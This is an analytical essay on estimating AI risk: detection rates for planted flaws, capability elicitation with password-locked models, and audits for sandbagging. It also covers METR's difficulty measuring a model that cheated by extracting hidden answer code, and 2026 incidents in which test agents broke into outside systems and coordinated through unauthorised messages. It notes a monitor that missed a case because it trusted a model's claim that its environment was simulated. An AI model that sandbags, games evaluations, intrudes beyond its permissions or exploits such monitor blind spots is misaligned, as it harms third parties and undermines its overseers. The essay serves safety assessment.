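The insurer can now run its own test. Suppose it plants 40 flaws that its audit missed, and monitoring catches 24 at a false alarm rate the staff can handle. The detection rate is 60% (95% interval 43% to 75%), so the miss rate is 40% (25% to 57%). Even the low end of the detection interval is above the required 31%.

The interval covers only sampling error among flaws like the planted ones, not the possibility that real flaws are harder to find. In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, the success rate on the hardest models was 43% of the rate on the easiest. If the insurer planted easy flaws and the real ones are harder to find by the same proportion, monitoring would catch only about 26% of the real ones. The chance of harm over two years would then be about 0.53%, slightly above the insurer's 0.5% limit.

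This ratio is useful for testing the decision, but it doesn't apply everywhere as a correction. It comes from an AI investigator that questioned models, while the insurer's monitor watches an agent at work. The insurer would do better to plant several kinds of flaw, including some that it has trained the agent to conceal, and use the detection rate for the hardest plausible kind. If it does, it shouldn't also apply the 43%, because that would count the same difficulty twice.

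Nobody has a trustworthy detection rate to adjust for a capable model that deliberately hides its aims. The insurer can still calculate that the chance of harm would be 0.72% if monitoring caught nothing. To stay within its limit without relying on monitoring, the insurer would need an audit that catches just over 72% of flaws instead of 60%, or a restriction on the agent that works whether or not anybody notices the flaw.

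## Estimating the chance of finding a dangerous capability

The insurer can plant leaks and count how many its monitor catches. The company that developed the insurer's agent also needs to know what harm the underlying model could help someone do, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. The company has one model to examine instead of thousands of sessions, and nobody can tell it the right answer.

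### Why a failed test proves little

Breaking into a realistic test network would prove that the model has the capability, but the model could fail and still have it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. Nobody can try every prompt, so it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, and a test score is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

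A success can also mislead, for instance if the model found the answer online. An evaluator can look for that in the transcript, but the transcript of a failure doesn't show what a better attempt would have achieved.

More attempts reduce the chance of missing a capability, but slowly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of software tasks that each model attempts six times. If all six attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. A hundred failures lower that limit to 3%, but an attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Mixed results are also common. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and succeeded in only some runs on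 the rest.

Developers nevertheless rely on tests that found no dangerous capability when they argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, calls this an inability argument. The simplest form, which the paper describes as naive, is that if the developer's own staff can't cause harm with the model, outsiders can't either. But outsiders may try much harder than the staff did.

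### Weak elicitation

The most ordinary reason evaluators miss an ability is that they didn't try hard enough or in the right way. For example, the prompt may be confusing, or the model may run out of its allotted computation halfway through. EU rules require developers of the most capable models to limit this problem. METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks before the real test, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough computation.

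Evaluators can test their elicitation methods on models with planted abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the locked ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning (further training) on a small set of examples.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Poor demonstrations left the model well short of its real ability, however many the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it produces itself. This often worked, but it did badly in mathematics when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

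That limit is worrying for dangerous capabilities because if a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write the good demonstrations that make fine-tuning so effective. Greenblatt and colleagues also thought their results weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the demonstrations came from an earlier version of Claude.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with a second kind of lock that was harder to undo. Prompting could recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning worked against the harder lock. The paper recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

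A newer experiment complicates that advice. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reused the 2025 models to compare existing methods with their own. Their method finds the internal components whose coordination changes most when a model underperforms, switches them off, and trains small adjustments in their place. The table shows the locked models' accuracy after each method.

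| Locked model | Five worked examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lock, base model | 58% | 28% | 52% |
| Original lock, instruction-tuned model | 51% | 18% | 52% |
| Harder lock, base model | 27% | 58% | 57% |
| Harder lock, instruction-tuned model | 28% | 29% | 39% |

An evaluator who used only fine-tuning would have put the second model's accuracy at 18%, when five examples in the prompt were enough to reach 51%. On the third model, fine-tuning did far better than the five examples. Fine-tuning was also unstable, with a spread of about 17 percentage points between runs on the first model, so part of its shortfall may be bad luck. This is a single preprint, but its results are a good reason to try several methods, each more than once, and report the best score.

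Locked abilities may be easier to recover than abilities hidden for other reasons. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. A team that recovers nine out of ten locked abilities should therefore treat 90% as an optimistic estimate of its detection rate.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new ability instead of revealing one it already had. The difference doesn't matter if anyone can download and retrain the model, because an ability that a few examples can add is then as dangerous as one that was there all along. But if outsiders can only send the model prompts, counting the new ability would overstate the risk.

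### Tests that are too easy or too short

If a model answers every question on a test correctly, its score shows only that it is at least as capable as the hardest question requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A much more capable successor would get the same score.

A short test has a similar limit, since a model that completes every one-hour task might not be able to sustain an intrusion lasting weeks. A test can also be too hard. If every model scores zero, the evaluator can't tell which are close to succeeding.

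Evaluators can check whether a test distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones by giving it to several models known to differ in ability. If the models get the same score, the test can't separate them. Evaluators should also count the tasks that the best model still fails. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that even its newly enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

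### Tests unlike real use

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Most real work isn't like that, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

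A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do under test conditions, but the model may perform worse or better outside them. It may perform better because a real attacker can pick the weakest target, work on it for months, and step in whenever the model gets stuck, while most automated tests allow none of this. Evaluators can check whether a score overstates or understates real-world performance by comparing it with results on a sample of real tasks, and by letting skilled people work alongside the model.

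### Abilities that appear with new tools

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that rival developers can't use.

More than a third of the available marks depended on the harness, the software surrounding the model. Critics cite this gap between the two figures as evidence that the higher one overstates Astra's ability. The lower figure is fairer for comparing companies, but a risk assessment should use the higher one if attackers could obtain or build a similar harness.

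The developer can't use locked models to measure this kind of miss, because the ability comes partly from the tool. It can test with the best tools available and repeat the test when better ones appear. It also needs a safety margin for tools that nobody has built yet, especially if it plans to publish the model for anyone to download.

### Sandbagging

A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2026)* distinguishes between hiding a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions and holding back effort on safety work, such as checking code for flaws. Only hiding a dangerous ability affects capability tests.

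Current models can sandbag when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a general knowledge test and then prompted them to aim for particular lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to these prompts. The experiment gives little indication of whether models would sandbag unprompted.

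*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below an ability that may be unknown. In its experiment, a model answers harmless data-analysis questions twice, once without comment and once with a note presenting them as a test of a dangerous capability. If the model does worse with the note, its score without the note shows the ability it was hiding. The comparison can't detect sandbagging in a model that underperforms both times, which might happen if it suspects a test even without the note.

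The most demanding test of sandbagging detection so far is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test unless given a password. The other three were harmless, though two of these had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. Another team had to identify the sandbagging models, first without being allowed to train any of the models and then with training allowed.

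| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Sandbaggers caught, out of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless models flagged, out of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Models classified correctly, out of 5 | 1 | 2 |

In the first phase, the auditors flagged every model except one, and the one they declared fit for release was a sandbagger. They had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Several prompts that should have made no difference improved the harmless models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'.

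Expectations can distort an audit. In one case, auditors put the chance that a harmless model was sandbagging at 95%. The model was a copy of a small, weak model, padded to look larger, so the auditors expected more from it and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

Training worked much better at revealing ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the task where the second one underperformed, and the researchers confirmed that result only after the game. The same training raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so improvement alone doesn't prove sandbagging. The size of the improvement can also mislead, since the second sandbagger gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password.

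These false alarms matter less in a risk assessment than they did in the game. The developer mainly needs to know what the model can do, and the higher score shows this whether or not the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training the model on the test task before measuring, to remove any sandbagging without first having to prove it.

The recommendation rests on little evidence, however. Recovering two abilities out of two is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 22%, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from locked models than from models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Training on demonstrations of other tasks helped with the model that underperformed broadly but was ineffective against selective sandbagging,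 so evaluators need a good demonstration of each dangerous task they care about.

Real test results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's safety report on the models it released on 17 November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and its results on some biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging, but chance or a change in what the model refuses to answer could also explain a small fall, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which it was.

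### How METR's scale ran out

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it predicts the model will complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range was less than five times the bottom.

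METR (2026) had far more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it examined before the model's release in June. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
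|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

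None of the three treatments is clearly right. When a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the task without cheating. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. For a cybersecurity assessment, some of the cheating is evidence of ability, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is a form of hacking.

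The suite also had too few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a human expert 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Even if Sol had never cheated, an estimate of 71 hours would have required extrapolating well beyond nearly all the data.

We can illustrate the effect on a risk estimate with an attack that has one difficult step, which would take an expert 40 hours. METR fits a logistic curve to results, and a simple curve of this kind gives the chance of success as h / (h + t), where h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task. We also assume a 10% chance that someone attempts the attack this year, and a 20% chance that it causes harm if the model completes the step.

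| 50% horizon | Chance of completing the step | Chance of harm this year |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 22% | 0.4% |
| 71 hours | 64% | 1.3% |
| 270 hours | 87% | 1.7% |

If the developer accepts a risk of up to 1%, whether the model is safe enough to release depends on how METR scores cheating. The horizons differ by a factor of 24, but the risks differ only by a factor of four because a probability can't exceed 100%. On a step that would take an expert 200 hours, the risks differ by a factor of 11. If the attack needed three independent 40-hour steps, they would differ by a factor of about 60.

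In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every 131 days for models released since 2023. At that pace, going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 20 months, so the measurement left Sol's place in the trend uncertain by that much.

METR considered none of its three estimates robust and turned to other evidence. Benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. METR concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement, the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That judgement was reasonable, but the trend only indicates what a new model is probably like and would not help identify a model well above it.

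The problem persists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

Some developers deal with this uncertainty by treating a dangerous capability as present whenever they can't rule it out. Under this rule, failing to find the capability with weak tests isn't enough to justify releasing a model without safeguards.

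OpenAI has applied the rule several times. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could use a computer, as High (the lower of the framework's two levels) in biological and chemical capability. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. It took the same approach to cybersecurity in the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

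OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development as well as at release. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later, the company began a limited release. According to Axios, it reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same cyber rating.

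By OpenAI's account, the August precaution proved justified in less than four weeks. If the company had waited for proof, it would have continued working during that time on a model at its highest danger level under weaker controls. We can't tell from one case how often such precautions turn out to be right, and the 2025 biology rating was not resolved as quickly.

Taken literally, the rule would apply to every model, since no test can exclude an ability. A developer therefore has to decide how small the remaining chance must be. Suppose it starts with a 30% chance that its model has the ability, and its tests would find the ability 60% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 15%. To get below 1%, the tests would need a detection rate of almost 98%. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the developer would have to test about 125 locked models without a single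 miss. The final game by Taylor and colleagues had two sandbaggers.

With current methods, a developer can therefore rarely rule out an ability that it had good reason to suspect. This is easier with a model that is clearly weaker than others already in safe use, because it is much less likely to have the ability to begin with.

### The cost of false alarms

Imagine 100 models in the same position, 30 of which have the dangerous ability. The tests find it in 18. The other 82 get a clean result, but the rule restricts them all as a precaution. Of those 82, 12 have the ability and 70 don't, so about 85% of the precautionary restrictions are false alarms.

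The rule can still be worthwhile. It adds safeguards to 12 dangerous models that would otherwise be released with too few, but it also restricts 70 harmless ones. If the safeguards prevent all the harm, the rule is worthwhile when releasing a dangerous model does more than about six times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. If they prevent only half, the ratio has to be more than about 12. Either condition is easy to meet when the capability could enable a mass-casualty attack, but perhaps not when it would only make spam slightly more convincing.

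Restricting a harmless model has drawbacks, though. The model may refuse to help a hospital's security staff test their own network, which leaves the hospital more exposed to attackers who use other tools. A developer can reduce this problem by giving vetted users fuller access, as Shah and colleagues recommend. Frequent false alarms could also lead the developer's staff to take a High rating less seriously.

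When capabilities are growing quickly, many false alarms mean acting too early. A developer that assumes a model's time horizon is four times the measured value will impose restrictions two doublings before they are needed, which is almost nine months at METR's doubling time of 131 days. More precise tests would shorten that period. In *Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) likewise expect better measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins.

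The rule lets developers lift restrictions after a convincing test finds no dangerous capability, which gives them a reason to pay for better tests but also to accept weak ones as convincing. Outside evaluators can limit this bias only if they are free to disagree in public. METR reports that OpenAI's review of its findings on Sol changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on confidential information. A developer that claims to have ruled out a capability should at least publish how often the same team, using the same tests, found abilities that somebody else had locked.

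## Checking the estimates against real incidents

Real incidents test a detection method on problems that nobody planned, unlike planted flaws and locked models, which researchers create. If an assessor assumes that a developer would notice within a month that its agent had broken into someone else's computers, a dated list of real break-ins can show that the assumption is wrong.

Such a list became possible in 2026, when AI agents from several companies entered or tried to enter outsiders' systems. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, with instructions to attack simulated targets.

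### The 2026 cases

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert from its own network. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

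On 18 June, another OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth, from January.

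Outsiders exposed other cases. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The UK AI Security Institute reported that during one of its tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The attempt failed, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

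The evidence is weakest for Google's Gemini. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian regional news site bzh.life, mentions in passing that Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May.

The table marks a date as unknown where these accounts do not establish it.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Found by | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
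| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | 11 July | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | Victim, then developer | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI agent) | 18 June | 11 August | Developer | By 24 September |
| Three organisations (Claude models) | April for the earliest | 24 July | Developer | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | Developer | 9 September |
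| German wiki (OpenAI agents) | Unknown | June for the posts; unknown for their origin | Victim, then outside researchers | 4 September |
| GitHub project (Mythos 5) | July | Unknown | Outside evaluator | By 9 September |
| Three companies (Gemini) | May | Unknown | Unknown | About 19 September |

### Who noticed

Developers found several of these cases by going back through old records. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, and by the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents. The discovery dates are therefore not independent of one another. Anthropic might have started looking much later if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack.

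Victims do not reliably notice intrusions. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of its breach from an email that OpenAI sent to a public address for security tips. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent.

Outside evaluators also found problems. OpenAI says that staff at the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a test of OpenAI models, and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. That hour does not include the detection delay, which is how long the activity had been going on before staff noticed it. On 29 July, Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests, told OpenAI about another incident.

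Journalists did not find any of the cases in the table whose finder is known, but they did affect disclosure. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that OpenAI publicly discussed the wiki posts only after a Reuters story.

### Discovery is earlier than disclosure

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and another 30 to tell the Australian authorities. The public learned of it up to two weeks later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September. Treating that date as the discovery date would give a delay of 98 days, almost twice the real one.

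Incident databases can add a further error when an entry is dated later than the events it describes. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, is dated 1 September, but the events took place between April and July, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. Time zones can also change a count by a day. The 84-day gap between the Medicare breach and the notification, which Australia's prime minister criticised, combines an American start date with an Australian end date. The gap was 83 days on Canberra time.

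In the wiki case, OpenAI may have detected the problem well before the researchers published. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations with links to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. If so, a record based on disclosure dates would make OpenAI's monitoring look slower than it was.

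A risk assessment should include both the date the developer discovers a failure and the date somebody tells the victim. The developer can stop the agent once it discovers the failure, but the victim can't fix the weakness that let the agent in until it is told, and other attackers may use that weakness in the meantime. After OpenAI's email arrived, Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real.

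### When does a failure start?

The delay in the Hugging Face case depends on what counts as the failure. The agents' unauthorised behaviour began inside OpenAI's research network about two months before they attacked anyone else, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* also notes. The dates below come from the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Failure | Start | Discovery | Delay |
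|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI traces it on 20 July | 9 days |
| Whole chain of events | 12 May, first message between agents | OpenAI traces the attack on 20 July | 69 days |
| Unauthorised messages between agents | 12 May | An internal team sees them in late May | About 2 weeks |

An assessor concerned about harm to outsiders should use the nine-day figure. The 69-day figure is more informative about how long an AI system can misbehave before its developer understands what is happening.

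The two-week figure raises a different problem, because it depends on what counts as detection. If detection means discovery by someone able to act, OpenAI arguably detected the behaviour several times before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders linked the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made repairs, but it resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

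Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. Missing a sign and failing to act on it are separate points in an event tree, and at least part of the problem here was how people responded to the alerts they had.

### Testing an assumed delay

Four rows of the table have usable dates for both when the incident started and when the developer discovered it. The delays are 9 days for Hugging Face, 54 for Medicare, between 85 and 114 for the earliest of Anthropic's three cases, and between 182 and 242 for its fourth, since Anthropic gives only the months. The average is between 83 and 105 days, or roughly three months.

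Suppose an assessor had assumed that failures take one month to discover on average, with the same chance of discovery every day. Only about one failure in 400 would then remain undiscovered for 182 days, and the chance of seeing at least one delay that long in a set of four would be about 1%. The assumption looks wrong for this kind of incident. Correcting it matters because, in the delay formula's first example, increasing the mean delay from one month to three raises the chance of harm over two years from 0.8% to about 2.4%.

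However, the insurer from the earlier sections can't simply reuse the three-month figure, because both companies ran these tests without many of their products' safeguards in order to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI believes that its product safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but even if that is right, they can't detect anything in tests where they are switched off.

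A risk model needs a figure for coverage, the share of an AI system's activity that a monitor examines. A monitor that examines half of the activity and catches 90% of the misbehaviour in that half catches about 45% overall. This assumes misbehaviour is equally common in both halves, which is optimistic if the unmonitored half consists of tests without safeguards.

### Testing an assumed detection rate

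A list of incidents normally leaves out the ones a detector missed unless a later search finds them, as happened at Anthropic.

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A random spot-check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so occasional sampling was unlikely to catch them.

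The July review missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. The review had therefore found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%. The true share is probably lower, because any incident still undiscovered would reduce it. Testing how well the reviewers read individual transcripts would not have revealed that some transcripts were missing from the review.

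Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is considerably better evidence than the July result because the search was much wider. But finding four out of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 40%, and the people who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like.

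METR (2026) reported on 31 August that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its evaluations. It called the scan preliminary and promised a fuller account. Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for that account before relying on the result.

Developers can also test new detectors on past incidents. Anthropic checked whether several of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents from its July report.

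| Safeguard | Incidents it would have caught, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity filters on a released model | 3 |
| Filters for dangerous actions in products such as its coding tool | 2 |
| New monitor that reads written reasoning after the event | 2 |

Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the new monitor's single miss showed a weakness that the human investigators had shared. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried Anthropic most, because it accepted the model's written claims that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic had relied heavily on the same kind of claims in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It withdrew that interpretation in September.

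Such replays tend to make a detector look better than it is when its designers have already studied the incidents, so the next incident will be a fairer test. OpenAI, for example, used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's detection rate for the behaviour involved.

Anthropic's audit identified all three planted saboteurs in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues. But the company says its auditing before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Anthropic's auditing may be good at finding deliberate sabotage, but it missed recklessness in an unfamiliar situation.

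### Why recorded delays are too short

A failure can't enter the record until somebody discovers it, so at any moment the record contains most of the failures that people find quickly and few of those that take years to find.

Suppose 100 failures start at evenly spaced times over a year, and each has a constant daily chance of being discovered. At the end of the year, an assessor averages the delays from start to discovery for the failures found so far.

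| True mean delay | Failures found by the end of the year | Average delay among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92 | 0.9 months |
| 3 months | 75 | 2.1 months |
| 1 year | 37 | 3.4 months |
| 3 years | 15 | 3.8 months |

The record is fairly accurate when detection is quick but almost useless when it is slow, because true mean delays of one year and three years give nearly the same average. Under these assumptions, the expected average cannot exceed four months, a third of the year, however slow detection is. The 2026 average of about three months is therefore compatible with a true mean delay of a year or more.

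As expected, the longest delay in Anthropic's record increased after a wider search. It was at most 114 days at the end of July and at least 182 days six weeks later.

An assessor can reduce this bias by grouping failures by the month they began and updating each month's count as new cases appear. January's failures have had more time to surface than June's, so a low June count in September is weak evidence that few failures began that month. The assessor can also measure delays with planted cases, which have a known start date and are counted even if no one finds them.

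A detection rate calculated from public lists could also be biased downward, because the lists leave out many of a detector's successes. When a monitor stops an agent within seconds, the developer may see no incident worth announcing. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. OpenAI said after the wiki case that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Until companies also record minor incidents and those they stop quickly, outsiders cannot tell how much this bias offsets the opposite one.

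### Estimating the cases nobody found

If two teams search the same records independently, a method called capture and recapture can estimate how many incidents the records contain. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the first team finds 30 incidents and the second finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, so its detection rate appears to be 40%. If its 20 incidents are 40% of the total, the total is 50. In general, for lists of length a and b with c incidents in common,

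estimated total = a × b / c

| | Second team found it | Second team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First team found it | 12 | 18 |
| First team missed it | 8 | 12 (estimated) |

The two teams have seen 38 different incidents between them, which leaves about 12 that neither has seen. This estimate is quite uncertain even if every assumption holds, because an approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 38, the number already seen, to about 61.

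The teams also have to agree on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, and the OECD monitor lists all three in a single entry. If differences in how the teams described events meant they recognised only nine of their 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 50 to 67.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the records contain another 20 incidents that neither team can recognise, because both use an AI reviewer that accepts an agent's claim to be in a simulation. The two lists still contain 30 and 20 incidents with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 50, but the true total is now 70, and 32 incidents are unseen instead of 12.

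The estimate can also be too low when both teams could find every incident but find the same kinds much more easily than others. The easy incidents appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes each team's search look more thorough than it was. The same happens if one team sees the other's list before it starts.

Anthropic's two searches are an extreme example. The July review found three incidents, and the later search found four, including those three. The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would leave no unseen incidents. But the same company ran both searches, used its own models in the later one, and already knew of all four incidents by then, so the result is almost no evidence of how many remain.

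Outside investigators could provide a more independent second list if they chose which records to search. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI set the terms and limited the review to roughly the week around the breach. The investigators therefore could not have used it to estimate how many incidents happened in May or June. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR lasts at least eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

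Even METR would miss whatever Anthropic's transcripts omit. A better second list would come from a different kind of evidence, such as network traffic or reports from the organisations that agents contacted.

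## How published assessments and rules treat missing detection

An assessor who suspects that some failures have gone unnoticed can raise the risk rating, leave a safety margin, look for evidence that doesn't depend on the test that may have missed them, or stop the work until detection improves. Published assessments usually combine these responses, and it can be hard to tell how much each one contributed to the decision.

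Assessors have little established guidance. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate the most capable general-purpose systems and cover narrower ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by independent experts, warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Because the report is a review of research, developers still have to decide how far to discount a test that finds no problem.

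### The safety margin in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes rules for dealing with this uncertainty. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models on the EU market, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code is one way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

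Developers who sign have to consider several sources of risk that involve detection, including a model's ability to evade human oversight, its ability to tell when someone is testing it, and a lack of explainability or transparency. All three amplify risk because they make other failures harder to catch. They also overlap, so a developer who scores each one separately may count the same gap three times.

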